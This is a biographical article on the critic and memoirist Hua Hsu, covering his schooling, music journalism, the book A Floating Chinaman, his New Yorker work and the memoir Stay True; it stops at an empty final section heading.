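# Hua Hsu: his career as a critic, professor and memoirist, and how he came to write about AI in college

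## Education and first years as a critic, to 2013

Hua Hsu, born in 1977, is an American cultural critic who writes about music, books, film and everyday life as evidence about the society around them. He teaches literature as a professor at Bard College, in New York State, and writes for The New Yorker as a member of its staff. Readers interested in AI usually first encounter him through his 2025 New Yorker essay, "What Happens After A.I. Destroys College Writing?" The Society of Fellows and Heyman Center for the Humanities at Columbia University listed only this article of his when it announced him as a speaker for its April 2026 panel, *Higher Education in the Age of AI*. By then he had been teaching for almost twenty years and writing for even longer, mostly about pop music and Asian American life.

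### Cupertino and Berkeley

Hsu's father left Taiwan in the early 1970s for graduate study in the United States. He had some hope of becoming a professor but became an engineer. Hsu was born in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois. The family moved to the suburbs of Dallas, then to southern California, and settled in Cupertino, south of San Francisco, when he was about nine. A year or two later his father went back to Taiwan to work in its new semiconductor industry, while Hsu and his mother stayed. Hsu told the radio host Jesse Thorn in 2022 that such arrangements were common enough in Cupertino that he would run into classmates at the airport when the winter holidays began.

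Hsu seems to have been interested in opinions before he was interested in music. Around 1986 his parents bought a television that came with a free portable AM radio. The radio picked up little besides the station that carried the San Francisco Giants, so he listened to baseball and to people talking about it with an authority that, he told Thorn, he did not feel in his own life. He started listening to rock after he put a hard-rock station's bumper sticker on his school binder and decided that he had better listen to the station. By high school he was writing about music for the school paper, including how much he hated Pearl Jam, and discovering that he could not describe what a guitar or a bass line sounded like.

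He was also making a zine, a small self-published magazine, usually photocopied and given away or sold cheaply. Nguyen's *Zine* starts from the scholar Janice Radway's definition, which adds that zines appear irregularly and circulate among people who share an alternative or special interest. Hsu told Publishers Weekly, in *The Rhythm of Friendship* (2022), that a zine had looked like a fairly low-risk way to put himself forward and feel part of a scene. His models were Giant Robot, which two men he idolised made in Los Angeles, and Grand Royal, the Beastie Boys' magazine. He told Brimmers (2018), in *On finding the time, space, and voice you need to write*, that he reckoned no more than twenty people had read his own. In retrospect he valued staying home at night to do something nobody had asked for, and he said he had tried to run his career the same way, spending a couple of weeks learning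 about one thing and then moving on to another.

A high-school debate tournament took Hsu to the University of California, Berkeley, where the record shops and bookshops overwhelmed him. He enrolled there in 1995 and graduated with a degree in political science in 1999. He had expected a campus full of people like himself but found mostly other Californians, among them Ken Ishida, the friend whose killing in 1998 became the subject of his memoir *Stay True*. He read no fiction and almost entirely about the recent past, in histories of the Black Panthers, the civil rights movement and the Asian American movement. He also read theory, and admitted to Arthur Ou in a February 2023 conversation titled *Hua Hsu* that as a young man he had found it useful partly for putting other people down.

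At Berkeley, Hsu also got the idea of becoming a professor. In *Hua Hsu*, an April 2024 conversation with Emmanuel Olunkwa, he described sitting in a lecture with 300 other students, learning about something like the wartime internment of Japanese Americans, and being furious that nobody had taught it to him before. He thought that he would be the one on the stage one day.

### The Harvard doctorate

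Hsu finished his PhD at Harvard in 2008, in a programme then called History of American Civilization. Some accounts describe the degree as American history, but they refer to the same programme. An author's note written before 2009, which the Los Angeles Review of Books carries under the title *Hua Hsu*, uses the programme's name at the time. Harvard now calls it American Studies, after the academic field that studies the United States through its history, literature and culture together. The programme trained students to combine the methods of those disciplines on a single problem.

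The older name dated from the programme's founding in 1937. According to Saint Louis University's *History of American Studies*, the field's first doctorate went to a Harvard student, Henry Nash Smith, in 1940. Much of that first generation's work was about what made American society exceptional. Hsu instead studied the United States in relation to China. He called his dissertation "Pacific Crossings: China, the United States, and Transpacific Imagination", where "transpacific" refers to the movement of people, books and ideas between Asia and the Americas. As the title indicates, it was about how people on each side of the Pacific imagined the two countries, a subject he returned to in his first book, *A Floating Chinaman* (2016).

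He arrived badly underread, by his own account, and had never opened *The Great Gatsby*. He studied Melville and the modernists while reviewing rap records on the side, and he told Olunkwa that in both he wanted to know how large a world these people could imagine and what limited it. He was struck by how casually now-canonical writers of the 1930s had held radical ideas of what society could be. He still prefers this kind of question to judging whether a book or an album is good, which he says has never been his strength.

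The essayist and critic Louis Menand, author of *The Metaphysical Club*, supervised Hsu's dissertation. Hsu chose him because Menand wrote well. In one class, Menand spent seven or eight minutes explaining deconstruction, a way of reading for the places where a text works against its apparent meaning, associated with the philosopher Jacques Derrida. He then said, "There, now you understand deconstruction. Have a good weekend." By this time Hsu had concluded that he would never be the student who produced the big idea in a seminar. He could, however, take a difficult idea and make it useful outside the classroom, as Menand was doing.

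Hsu later took a more mixed view of that lesson. He told Olunkwa that teaching and writing both involve choosing contexts that steer someone towards a conclusion until it seems inevitable, which he called "a little dastardly". A listener who enjoys an elegant eight-minute story about deconstruction may well think he understands more than he does. Hsu said he was now more inclined to walk down the path with the reader and point out other things along the way.

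Harvard's social world was also new to him. When other people on the East Coast talked about pitching *The New Yorker*, he wondered whether it was different from *New York* magazine. He told Park and Xu in *An Interview with Hua Hsu* that the undergraduates he taught as a teaching assistant were more sophisticated readers than he was, and that he assumed they would soon overtake him and become his editors.

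### Reviewing records

Hsu began working as a journalist before his doctorate and continued during it. According to Humthrush's *Hua Hsu on Suspended in Time*, he was a music journalist focused on hip-hop in the late 1990s and early 2000s. He wrote for the music magazines URB, Vibe and The Wire, the online magazine Slate and the New York weekly the Village Voice, and later in the decade for The Atlantic. He told Brimmers that his early pieces were all puns, wordplay and funny references because he wanted the prose to convey the excitement of the music. Later he cared much more about structure and where on the page to reveal something.

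Interviewing musicians dispelled some of Hsu's beliefs. At Berkeley he had imagined something like a civil war between underground rap and the major labels. In a record-shop queue there, he was puzzled to see a member of the Mystik Journeymen, a group that sold its own tapes on the pavement outside, buying a CD by the much better-known E-40. Hsu wondered whether he was buying it ironically. The young artists Hsu profiled a few years later cared far less about "underground" and "mainstream" than writers and fans did.

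Hsu told Park and Xu that around 2000 there were enough magazines for people to cover their rent by writing about music. But a freelancer might review a rap record one week and write an artist's promotional biography the next. Hsu conceded to Olunkwa that this implicates a critic in the business he is judging, even though nobody is pressuring him. After Hsu reviewed a De La Soul album for Slate in the mid-2000s, a reader wrote in to ask why a communist Chinese woman was now writing music reviews.

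Hsu plays down what he was learning in these years. He told Park and Xu that writing is a performance of authority. For both a student's essay and a New Yorker review, he said, the writer reads everything available, plays an expert for a week or two, and can then forget it. This understates what he gains from the reading, since by his own description he ends up knowing a good deal. But it fits someone who first admired authority as a boy, listening to strangers talk at length about baseball on the radio.

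### Vassar

Hsu was teaching at Vassar College, in Poughkeepsie, New York, before 2009. The author's note in the Los Angeles Review of Books lists him as teaching there and describes a book published in 2009 as forthcoming. He may have started in 2007, since he told Olunkwa he had been giving students advice since that year. If so, he took the job before finishing his doctorate.

Vassar is a small liberal arts college, centred on undergraduate teaching across the humanities, sciences and arts. Teachers are usually drawn to such colleges by smaller classes and one-to-one contact with students, the reasons a newly hired scientist gives in Vassar College's *New Faculty Members Hit Ground Running*. It was very different from the 300-seat lecture hall in which Hsu had once pictured himself. He taught in the English department, and his subjects have included Asian American literature. By 2018 he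 was an associate professor and directed the college's American Studies programme, and he stayed until 2022.

Hsu says the one thing he has consistently told students is that college should leave them able to explain why they think something "sucks". He told Brimmers that he could not write if he did not teach, or teach if he did not write, and that a class was an hour or two in which a group of people improvised a community that left no transcript. He also told Olunkwa that he could not make a living from writing alone. His commute took five hours there and back, and he used the time to compose sentences in his head.

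Hsu served on the editorial board of *A New Literary History of America* (Bard College, 2022), a project that combined his scholarly and journalistic interests. The rock critic Greil Marcus and the Harvard literature professor Werner Sollors edited the large multi-author volume, which Harvard University Press published in 2009.

### Two essays on the mainstream

"The End of White America?", the cover story of The Atlantic for January and February 2009, brought Hsu a much larger audience. The Atlantic's summary, reproduced in NewsOne's *White America Reacts*, cited a Census Bureau report that white people could be a minority in the United States as early as 2042. Hsu asked what being white would mean once whiteness no longer defined the mainstream, and whether anyone would mourn the change.

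He opened with *The Great Gatsby*, which he had first read in graduate school, and its allusion to an early twentieth-century white supremacist tract that warned of "colored migration". He then turned to hip-hop. Throughout the twentieth century, Hsu argued, white artists and producers had taken up Black musical inventions and made them safe for white listeners, as happened with rock and roll and Elvis Presley. In his view, this had not happened with hip-hop, despite Eminem. Hip-hop first opposed the pop mainstream, then became the mainstream and found a worldwide audience on its own terms. Its Black originators therefore no longer saw whiteness as a threat or an ideal, but as "kitsch to be appropriated". The music blog Wayne&Wax quoted the hip-hop section at length in *Welcome to Brownsville*.

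His main example was the music mogul Sean Combs, who held lavish annual "white parties," where guests had to wear white, in the Hamptons, a summer resort for wealthy New Yorkers near the setting of Fitzgerald's novel. In 2004 Combs displayed a 1776 copy of the Declaration of Independence at the party. When a London newspaper brought up the novel, he replied, "I am the Great Gatsby." Hsu also looked at white Americans who wanted to escape whiteness. *The End of White America?* discusses William "Upski" Wimsatt, a professor's son and graffiti artist who argued in *Bomb the Suburbs* (1994) that white kids steeped in Black culture could help repair the country's race relations.

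In the passage that The Dish picked out in *The Newest Minority* (2009), Hsu expected "dislocations and resentments along the way", but thought that the next forty years would probably weaken racial hierarchies for everyone, rather than reverse them, and produce a culture readier to treat people as individuals. His inference from symbols to power is doubtful. A Black millionaire who can treat old-money manners as a costume is good evidence about prestige, but rather weak evidence about who gets hired or who owns a house. The forty years are not over, but the resentments came at once. Hsu received a torrent of letters and email, and in 2018 he told Brimmers that much of what he then saw in American politics had begun at about that time, just before the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of 2009.

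Hsu's essay "Wokking the Suburbs", published in the food magazine Lucky Peach in 2012, is about Monterey Park, outside Los Angeles, the first suburb Chinese people would drive hours to for a meal. In the passage that Longreads reprinted, Hsu writes that the typical Chinese American restaurant served saucy, deep-fried dishes as a concession to outsiders, which led to rumours of a secret menu for everyone else. Monterey Park had enough Chinese customers, with enough money, for restaurants to support themselves by selling neck bones and chicken feet, so cooks no longer had to make concessions and "mainstream" stopped meaning anything in particular.

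This argument is more solid than the one in The Atlantic because it explains how a change in customers changes the food being served. Hsu was also careful about class. The immigrants who built these suburbs could mostly live where they liked, unlike the residents of the old urban Chinatowns, and they came for good schools and space. He followed the pattern from the San Gabriel Valley around Monterey Park to Santa Clara County, where the technology industry contributed to it, and to the outer rings of Houston and Dallas. His own family had lived in two of these places, outside Dallas and later in Cupertino, which is in Santa Clara County. The essay made him a finalist for the 2013 James Beard Award for food writing, according to Bard College.

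## A Floating Chinaman and The New Yorker, 2014 to 2021

Hsu's first book, *A Floating Chinaman: Fantasy and Failure Across the Pacific*, which Harvard University Press published in June 2016, centers on a Chinese novelist who wrote in English in 1930s New York and failed. The cooks of Monterey Park had enough Chinese customers to ignore outsiders' tastes, but the novelist didn't have enough Chinese readers to do the same. Hsu says in the introduction that the book is "essentially about who gets to speak for China" (quoted in Min Hyoung Song, *Serious Literature*, 2016). Many people in the United States between the world wars knew something about China, but the public took only a few of them seriously, and Hsu wanted to know how those few had managed it.

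The book's subject and the idea of a "transpacific imagination" both came from his dissertation. He had long been collecting material, and around the book's publication he said he had bought his favourite photograph of the novelist, H. T. Tsiang, maybe ten years earlier, when he would still have been a doctoral student.

### The China experts

Hsu first came across Pearl Buck, the most successful of the experts, in middle school. In *China in the American Imagination*, his account of the research, he recalls that a well-meaning teacher paired up the boys and girls and had them walk to the bleachers and back, each boy ten paces ahead of his "wife". She told them that this was what it was like in China. Then she handed out copies of Buck's novel *The Good Earth*, in which Hsu doesn't remember any of the women walking ten paces behind the men.

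Buck, the daughter of American missionaries, grew up in China and spoke Chinese. *The Good Earth* (1931), about a poor farmer named Wang Lung, sold a million and a half copies in its first year, according to *Tsiang of China*, a review by the literary scholar M. Lynn Weiss in The Common Reader. The novel won a Pulitzer Prize, and Buck won the Nobel in 1938. Hsu is fairly generous to her. He thinks she identified with Chinese people, disliked the condescension of most missionaries, and meant her novels to correct the racist portrayals in books then available to Americans.

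Hsu first planned to write about Buck's influence, which turned out to be mostly on other writers. Her success created a market for books about China and made the "China expert" a public figure. The novelist Alice Tisdale Hobart and the journalist Edgar Snow were among those who benefited. Carl Crow went to Shanghai in 1911 to work for an English-language newspaper, opened an advertising firm there in 1918, and later wrote *400 Million Customers* (1937), a bestselling guide to doing business in China. Hsu noticed that advertisers sell people a better version of themselves, and wondered whether Crow's idealised modern Chinese customer worked on American readers in the same way.

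All these writers liked China, or at least wanted Americans to. But Hsu found that book after book described the Chinese as mellow, thrifty, shy and somehow innocent of the modern world. Even Crow, who knew the country well, called one of his books *The Chinese Are Like That*.

The experts also competed with one another. Buck's only real rival for influence was Henry Luce, the publisher of Time and Life. As the Cold War approached and her standing slipped, she wrote a novel that portrayed a thinly disguised Luce as sad and impotent. Hsu had not expected jealousy to become one of his themes. He came to think that it drives art as much as beauty or truth does, and in 2018 he wrote an essay on rivalry and creativity for Lapham's Quarterly.

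For most of this period the experts paid little attention to the Chinese people living nearby. Hsu argues that they turned to Chinese Americans only late, to revive the public's declining interest in China, and Song finds this convincing. The new interest lasted, but not in the way the experts had hoped. Hsu draws on the historian Ellen Wu to describe how Chinese Americans became a "model minority" whose success could advertise the United States abroad.

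### H. T. Tsiang

Tsiang was one of the people the experts overlooked. Born in China in 1899, he joined the left wing of the Kuomintang, the nationalist party, and left after Chiang Kai-shek took power. The Nation's 2019 essay *H.T. Tsiang, the Flâneur of Socialist Fiction* describes how he got into the United States through a loophole for students in the Chinese Exclusion Act, which barred most Chinese immigrants. He wanted to be a revolutionary writer, and he enrolled at Stanford, Columbia and the New School without finishing a degree at any of them.

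Tsiang had the bad luck to self-publish his first novel, *China Red*, in 1931, the year *The Good Earth* came out. It consists of letters between a Chinese student in America and the woman he loves back home, but they mostly argue about racism in the United States, whether American experts on China are really experts, and the future of communism. Hsu requested the novel at the New York Public Library and was puzzled enough to photocopy it. He then bought a copy on eBay that still had its back cover, where Tsiang had printed excerpts from two publishers' rejection letters. It was signed, as was every other first edition Hsu found, because Tsiang had sold the books himself from a suitcase around lower Manhattan.

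In *The Hanging on Union Square* (1935), Tsiang went further and filled the opening pages with rejections. One correspondent advised him to rewrite the story as a straightforward realistic novel, but the book is far from realistic. Mr. Nut, a penniless would-be businessman, wanders around Union Square among characters called Miss Stubborn and Mr. System, and slowly becomes a radical. When he is ready to kill himself, Mr. Wiseguy proposes selling tickets to his suicide.

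The commercial publisher Robert Speller released Tsiang's third novel, *And China Has Hands* (1937), about a laundryman in New York's Chinatown. An assassin shoots the laundryman at the end, and the narrator remarks that the laundryman dies poor, unlike his cousin "Wong Lung", who made a million as the hero of *The Good Earth*. Tsiang also appears briefly in the novel as a poet peddling his own books at a rally, where a bureaucrat scolds him for never having won a Guggenheim fellowship.

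Tsiang did not hide his envy in his letters either. An essay in Post45, a journal of literary studies, quotes a line from Hsu's work in which Tsiang explains how writers such as Buck made their names: "Because they wrote best sellers. That's all." His most painful moment came when someone recommended his work to the publisher Richard Walsh, Buck's husband. Tsiang had already compared her career as an expert to prostitution, and Walsh turned him down. The novelist Viet Thanh Nguyen (2016), who retells this in his review for The New York Times, places the insult in *China Red*. Hsu places the attacks on Buck in the two later novels, which fits the dates better, since *China Red* came out just as she was becoming famous.

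In the early 1940s the immigration authorities held Tsiang on Ellis Island and nearly deported him. He wrote letters to anyone who might help, including Eleanor Roosevelt, and won. He then moved to Hollywood, where he staged a one-man *Hamlet* set in a nudist colony and played small, often stereotyped parts in films, including the houseboy in the original *Ocean's Eleven*. He also acted in a film that Buck had written.

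Hsu learned about these years from a heavy folder in the basement of the UCLA library. It held the FBI's surveillance file on Tsiang, which the labour historian Josephine Fowler had obtained and which came to the library with her papers after her death. Agents had interviewed Tsiang's friends, who called him funny, cranky, lazy and indefatigable. The agents had also searched his poems and novels for hidden meanings. Hsu felt proud of Tsiang when he read their amateur literary criticism, because Tsiang "had found his readers."

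The book's title, *A Floating Chinaman*, also comes from Tsiang. He had used it for a novel whose manuscript is lost or which, as Nguyen suggests, he may never have written.

### How reviewers judged it

Nguyen called *A Floating Chinaman* a "smart new book", and his one complaint was that he wanted to hear much more about Hollywood. Weiss was even more enthusiastic and admired the book's structure. Its six chapters alternate between the successful writers and Tsiang, so a reader goes from Crow's cheerful customers to a man who cannot get his novel printed.

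Song, a professor of English at Boston College, had more reservations. He praised Hsu's portrait of Tsiang and his historical context, but found that the book "stutters". Hsu introduces one character, then another in the next paragraph, and repeats anecdotes and quotations in later chapters. Song considered these errors of style, but they also looked deliberate to him, a way of keeping attention on the material Hsu had found and of adding to the social settings in which Buck and Tsiang moved on such unequal terms. This generous defence works better for the number of characters than for the repeated anecdotes, because a book about a whole scene of competing writers needs a lot of people in it.

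A harder problem with using Tsiang as the main case is that he was a very strange novelist, so his failure doesn't clearly show that Americans refused to listen to Chinese writers. Song read *And China Has Hands* "with acute embarrassment". Lin Yutang, a Chinese essayist whom Walsh also published, was popular with much the same public. Nguyen allows that a more talented Tsiang might have succeeded, but thinks it more likely that he would have had to become an accommodating interpreter of Chinese culture, as Lin was. Tsiang's own record gives this some support, since Weiss points out that a publisher finally accepted him when he turned to the familiar story of an immigrant. One eccentric's career can't prove much about a whole industry, but it suggests that publishers would take a Chinese writer who wrote the kind of book they already knew how to sell.

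Hsu replies, in a line that Song quotes, that "anyone who self-publishes an 'American Epic' is worth investigating". He has a point. Successful authors leave reviews and sales figures behind, but almost nobody keeps a record of rejection as Tsiang did when he printed his on the covers of his books.

Hsu also helped Tsiang find readers. When the small Kaya Press brought *The Hanging on Union Square* back into print for the first time since 1935, Hsu contributed a comment to the press's *H. T. Tsiang NEWS*, comparing finding a first edition to "slipping into another person's hallucination". Penguin Classics published the novel in 2019 in a series for Asian Pacific American Heritage Month, with an introduction by Hsu. The scholar Floyd Cheung, who had worked on Tsiang's revival since the early 2000s, edited the text. The essay in The Nation points out that the novel is an odd fit for the series,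 since it barely mentions China and Mr. Nut describes himself as "very Anglo-Saxon, Teutonic and Yankee". On this reading, Tsiang was above all a communist writing for workers, but people now remember him as Chinese instead. This also matters for Hsu's book, because a study of who spoke for China will naturally emphasize what Tsiang said about China.

### Joining The New Yorker

Hsu began contributing to The New Yorker in 2014 and became a staff writer in 2017, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Think Forum*. In the autumn of 2014 he wrote short pieces for the website, on subjects such as *The Simpsons* in China and a city covered in graffiti. By 2016 he was reviewing pop music in the print magazine, which also ran an excerpt from *A Floating Chinaman*.

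He did all this while teaching at Vassar and running its American studies programme. He also held fellowships at New America, a Washington think tank, and at the New York Public Library's Cullman Center, where writers work on books in residence. New America appointed him to its 2016 class of fellows, whose year began in September 2015 (New America, 2015). *Meet the 2024–2025 Fellows of the Dorothy and Lewis B. Cullman Center* (New York Public Library, 2024) lists him among the center's prominent past fellows. The center is in the library's main building on Fifth Avenue, where Hsu had first read *China Red*.

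Bard College states that Hsu was "nominated for a Pulitzer Prize in criticism in 2018", but he was not a finalist. The art critic Jerry Saltz won that year, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jerry Saltz of New York Magazine* lists the finalists as Carlos Lozada of The Washington Post and Manohla Dargis of The New York Times. The New Yorker most likely entered Hsu's work. The prize office calls such work an entry and, in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, discourages writers from describing themselves as nominated because their work was entered.

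### Whiteness, pop and the Asian American canon

In July 2016 Hsu returned to the subject of his Atlantic cover story. *The New Meaning of Whiteness* (Hsu, 2016) traced how whiteness became a category and then turned to the Obama years. Hsu gave reasons why poorer white people might feel resentful, and expected elections to become more divisive as they tried to hold on to the advantages whiteness had brought them. This was not a bold forecast, since Donald Trump won the Republican nomination that same month. But Hsu's emphasis had changed, because he was now trying to explain the resentment that in 2009 he had treated as a downside on the way to something better.

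His music writing was often more personal. In January 2017, ten days after George Michael died, he published an essay about listening to Michael in Taiwan, where he had spent many school holidays. The title of his piece on Kendrick Lamar that spring refers to the rapper's sense of debt to those who came before. He once gave a talk at Sarah Lawrence College on identity, marginality and the first-person voice in criticism, "masquerading as a talk about the suburbs and loss". That description also fits his writing, which tends to start with where he was when he heard or read something and get to the argument later. He also wrote columns about Björk, Alice Coltrane and, in 2019, Holly Herndon, who makes music with machines.

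In March 2018 Hsu published *How to Sell a Thought*, a long profile for which he followed 88rising, a music and media company that Sean Miyashiro had founded in 2015 to promote Asian and Asian American performers. The profile describes how the company was making a place for Asians in hip-hop. Its work resembled Carl Crow's earlier business of presenting Asia to American customers, except that the performers were Asian themselves. RADII's *A Pivotal Moment in Asian Music History* counted Hsu's article among several "glowing" American profiles and contrasted it with less favorable opinions from people who knew both China and the United States. One was the rapper Bohan Phoenix, who had helped 88rising early on with the Chinese group Higher Brothers. He agreed that the company had raised the profile of Asian artists but thought it cared too much about hype.

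In "The Asian-American Canon Breakers" (January 2020), Hsu wrote about Frank Chin, Jeffery Paul Chan, Shawn Wong and Lawson Fusao Inada, who shared Tsiang's temper but had much better luck. They put together *Aiiieeeee!* (1974), the first major anthology of Asian American fiction, and the novelist Ishmael Reed called them the Four Horsemen. They "had no interest in being loved", Hsu writes in a passage that appears in ArtsJournal's *'The Four Horsemen Of Asian-American Literature'* (2020), "especially by white people". When an editor wanted to tidy up Chin's grammar, Chin answered with a string of insults about her race and sex.

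That story also points to what later critics disliked about the anthology. In a passage quoted by The Paris Review, the scholar King-Kok Cheung argued that its editors, while attacking whites for demeaning Asians, had treated originality, daring and courage as masculine traits. Chin's best-known target was a woman, Maxine Hong Kingston. He accused her for years of faking Chinese tradition to please white readers, much as Tsiang had attacked Buck. Hsu published a profile of Kingston in The New Yorker that June, five months after his essay on Chin and the others.

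## Stay True, the Pulitzer Prize and the move to Bard, 2022 to 2024

When Hsu profiled Maxine Hong Kingston in June 2020, he had spent much of the previous year working on a memoir strongly influenced by her. Her novel *Tripmaster Monkey* follows a pretentious Chinese American student from Berkeley who has a confident Japanese American friend. Hsu said on *Poured Over*, Barnes & Noble's books podcast, that parts of the memoir felt like outtakes from the novel. Doubleday published the memoir, *Stay True*, on September 27, 2022. It is about his friendship at Berkeley with Ken Ishida, who died in a carjacking in the summer of 1998, before their final year, and about how Hsu understood the loss.

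### The friendship and the faxes

At thirteen, Hsu heard Nirvana's "Smells Like Teen Spirit" on the radio before his classmates did, and he got into the habit of judging people by what they had discovered. Ken, who lived in the same dormitory, joined a fraternity, wore Abercrombie & Fitch and liked the Dave Matthews Band, and Hsu dismissed him. Ken's ease bothered Hsu even more because Ken was Asian American, and the other people Hsu had met with that kind of ease were white. Hsu attributed Ken's confidence to his family having been in the United States for generations, though few outsiders would have noticed any difference between the two of them.

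Ken was harder to categorize than Hsu had assumed. He recommended a book by the post-Marxist theorists Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe, which Hsu pretended to know. When a casting director for MTV's reality show *The Real World* visited Ken's fraternity, Hsu assumed that Ken wanted to be on television. Ken had gone partly to ask why the show had never included an Asian American man, and she replied that Asian American men didn't have the personalities for it. Hsu told Thorn that it was braver to want more from television, as Ken did, than to mock it from a distance. Hsu and Ken started a screenplay that made fun of Hollywood's stereotypes, but never finished it. Ken also wrote an essay for Hsu's zine, but Hsu didn't print it, according to *"Stay True" by Hua Hsu* in the Asian Review of Books.

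Hsu had expected to find friends at college who shared his tastes. Commonweal quotes his phrase for them, "Variations on the theme of me". He and Ken eventually had a ritual of listening to a Pearl Jam song together before their final exams.

The early chapters are about Hsu's father, who had gone back to Taiwan and helped with his son's geometry homework by fax. The two also wrote about baseball and music. His father looked for Hsu's favourite songs in the cassette stalls of Taipei and faxed back his opinions. If he thought he had been too stern, he sent another fax to explain himself. "Even a tumble can teach you how to climb, next time," he wrote in one. Hsu mostly felt he had better things to do. He told Ou that the faxes are about miscomprehension, and that his father doesn't remember writing many of them. The faxes prepare the reader for the story of Ken, who also paid patient attention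 to Hsu and got little credit for it at the time.

### Philosophy and unreliable memory

Hsu quotes Aristotle, Ken and his own father as equals. He takes from Jacques Derrida the idea that friends begin preparing, when they first meet, for one of them to outlive the other. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought he got more from the anthropologist Marcel Mauss than from Derrida. Mauss observed that people usually wait before returning a gift, and that a relationship grows in the meantime. His essay on gifts came out in 1923, in a journal issue that opened with a memorial to scholars who had died in the First World War.

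Hsu told Park and Xu that these citations were a gesture towards his eighteen-year-old self, who would have needed Derrida to have an honest conversation about friendship. So they are partly a joke, though he also finds what Derrida and Aristotle say quite beautiful. The passage on Mauss has a larger purpose, because if a gift can be returned years later, a book written two decades later can still be a reply to Ken.

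Ken left a copy of E. H. Carr's *What Is History?* at Hsu's apartment. Hsu had told him that history is a tale and that you have to decide whether you trust the storyteller. *Stay True by Hua Hsu* (Kuipers, 2023) applies that remark to the memoir. Hsu wrote it mostly from memory and did not check many of his memories until late. When friends who appear in the book pointed out mistakes, he kept many of the errors because they felt more real. He said on Sam Fragoso's podcast Talk Easy that he wanted to write his memories in a way that was true to how they feel as memories.

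The method is honest about memory, but a reader cannot tell which details are wrong. Hsu's journals from the time gave him some protection against flattering himself, because they recorded, embarrassingly, what he had felt. He also distrusts beautiful writing, which he thinks can blackmail a reader into an emotion, and he gave the facts of the killing as plainly as the police reports did. The photographs between chapters have no captions. Hsu compared them to those in W. G. Sebald's books, which had persuaded him that Sebald's inventions were true.

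### Writing to find out

As soon as Hsu heard that Ken was dead, he bought a journal and began writing down inside jokes and small memories that he never wanted to forget. He also wrote Ken a letter about everything he had missed. His friends asked him to deliver a eulogy because he had already written so much, and they all contributed to it. Hsu told Barnes & Noble that he didn't know whether the eulogy was good, but that it was exactly how he felt that week. He said he tried for years to recapture the feeling of having found the precise words. In a campus talk reported by Bwog, a Columbia student site, he said that writing had helped him cope but had also made him more isolated, because he let go on the page instead of with other people.

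For the next twenty years he moved the notes from one computer to the next and went back to them a few times a year. He thought of his music reviews as practice. If he couldn't describe the rapper Nelly's voice, he told Brimmers, how was he going to describe looking at a casket? In that June 2018 interview he said that he had started the book but had no idea what it would look like and was still waiting for the first sentence. The interview is good evidence for his later account because he gave it four years before publication, when he had no finished book to fit the story to.

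At that stage he planned to interview all his friends for a group biography and add histories of the fax machine, the early internet and alternative culture, which would have made the book about four times as long as it is. He planned this partly out of insecurity, because he didn't think anyone cared about a whole book on two Asian American guys, so their friendship would have to represent the 1990s. He came to find this dishonest, because he and Ken had used email without knowing anything about its history. He thought that memoirists often know too much at every moment of their own stories.

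His fellowship at the Cullman Center, in 2019 and 2020, required him to write every day. He filled his office with things he had kept and made playlists for particular months of the 1990s. In Ploughshares' *Those who are still around have an obligation to honor that tragedy*, he describes finding a letter that his roommate Anthony, worried that Hsu wasn't dealing with Ken's death, had sent him just after the funeral. Hsu had never acknowledged it. One of the first things he did at the center was answer it, although he and Anthony talked every few days and Anthony had forgotten sending it.

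Hsu usually maps out a piece before he writes it, but with *Stay True*, he told Barnes & Noble, "I just kind of had to write it to figure out what it was." His friends knew he was working on something about them, but he couldn't explain what. He told Thorn that the book didn't materialise when he talked about it, but when he sat down and tried to write it, something would happen that had never happened before.

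Hsu had considered cutting his parents from *Stay True*. Then he reached the scene near the end in which a therapist he saw in graduate school asks about his family. At the time, he thought she was making assumptions about them. While writing the scene, he realized that she had been asking how a household forms a person, and that he couldn't explain his reaction to Ken's death without explaining where he came from. So he kept his family in, near the beginning.

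The notes for the unfinished screenplay also changed the book. Rereading them, he felt that he was there with Ken, and he began addressing him as "you" without planning to. When he read the passage later, he realised that it worked. The tone surprised him too. In his twenties he had written as if Ken's death was the saddest thing that would ever happen to any of them, but in his forties he found that he was enjoying his friends' company again. He told Publishers Weekly that the writing became cathartic once he understood that the book had to include the happiness too.

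The first full draft was about twice the length of the finished book. Hsu cut it to around 60,000 words, removing a long chapter on high-school debate and digressions about criticism and the art of description. He told Ou he had realised the book was a 60-minute cassette, not a double album. He had needed to write the first version alone, but he talked to other people more as he turned it into a book. Friends read the parts they were in, and his editor suggested using the photographs. He learned what he had to say by drafting, and then had to work out how much of it was useful to anyone else.

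Hsu presents all this as an exception. He told Barnes & Noble that with criticism and reporting, he already more or less knows what the story is going to be. Yet when Alta Journal asked him why he writes, he answered in general terms that he wrote to figure out his position on things. The two remarks are consistent if he does most of the figuring out for a magazine piece before he starts typing, while reading and composing sentences on the train, whereas for *Stay True* he had nothing to read except his own notes.

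### Prizes and reviews

The editors of The New York Times Book Review named *Stay True* one of the ten best books of 2022 (Penguin Random House, 2022, *NYTBR "10 Best of 2022"*). The Washington Post did the same. On March 23, 2023, the book won the National Book Critics Circle award for autobiography. The committee chair, Heather Scott Partington, praised Hsu for showing how earnest teenagers "seek to define themselves in dichotomies" (Varno, 2023, *Announcing the 2022 NBCC Award Winners*).

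The Pulitzer followed in May, the first in a new category for memoir or autobiography, with a prize of $15,000. According to Bard College's *Bard Professor Hua Hsu's Stay True Wins the Pulitzer Prize for Memoir*, such books had previously competed with biographies, and some jurors had urged the board to separate them. The citation, in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Stay True, by Hua Hsu*, calls the book "an elegant and poignant coming of age account" of intense friendships and random violence. The finalists were Chloé Cooper Jones and Ingrid Rojas Contreras. Hsu hadn't known the category existed. He told Olunkwa that his mother screamed when she heard and that, having sat on judging panels himself, he considered the prize luck rather than an achievement.

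Reviewers mostly agreed with the juries. The New York Review of Books compared the killing to a volcanic eruption whose ash preserves the life that came before it, and said the book's second half follows the course of grief, in waves that come further and further apart. Kuipers thought Hsu had expanded the idea of what a memoir can do.

Substantial criticism of *Stay True* is hard to find. The most serious reservation comes from readers Hsu has quoted, who told him they had a strong sense of Ken's effect on people but couldn't picture him. Hsu has given two explanations. He told Thorn that the vagueness was probably somewhat intentional, because Ken is almost a hero to him and hard to reduce to flesh and bones. He admitted to Park and Xu that he has a hard time describing how anyone looks, moves or sounds, and that readers could mistake this weakness for an artistic choice. The second explanation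 is more convincing, since he had been complaining about the same difficulty for years. The vagueness is a limitation in a book meant to keep one person from being forgotten, though the anecdotes about Ken make up for much of it.

### Bard and the work since

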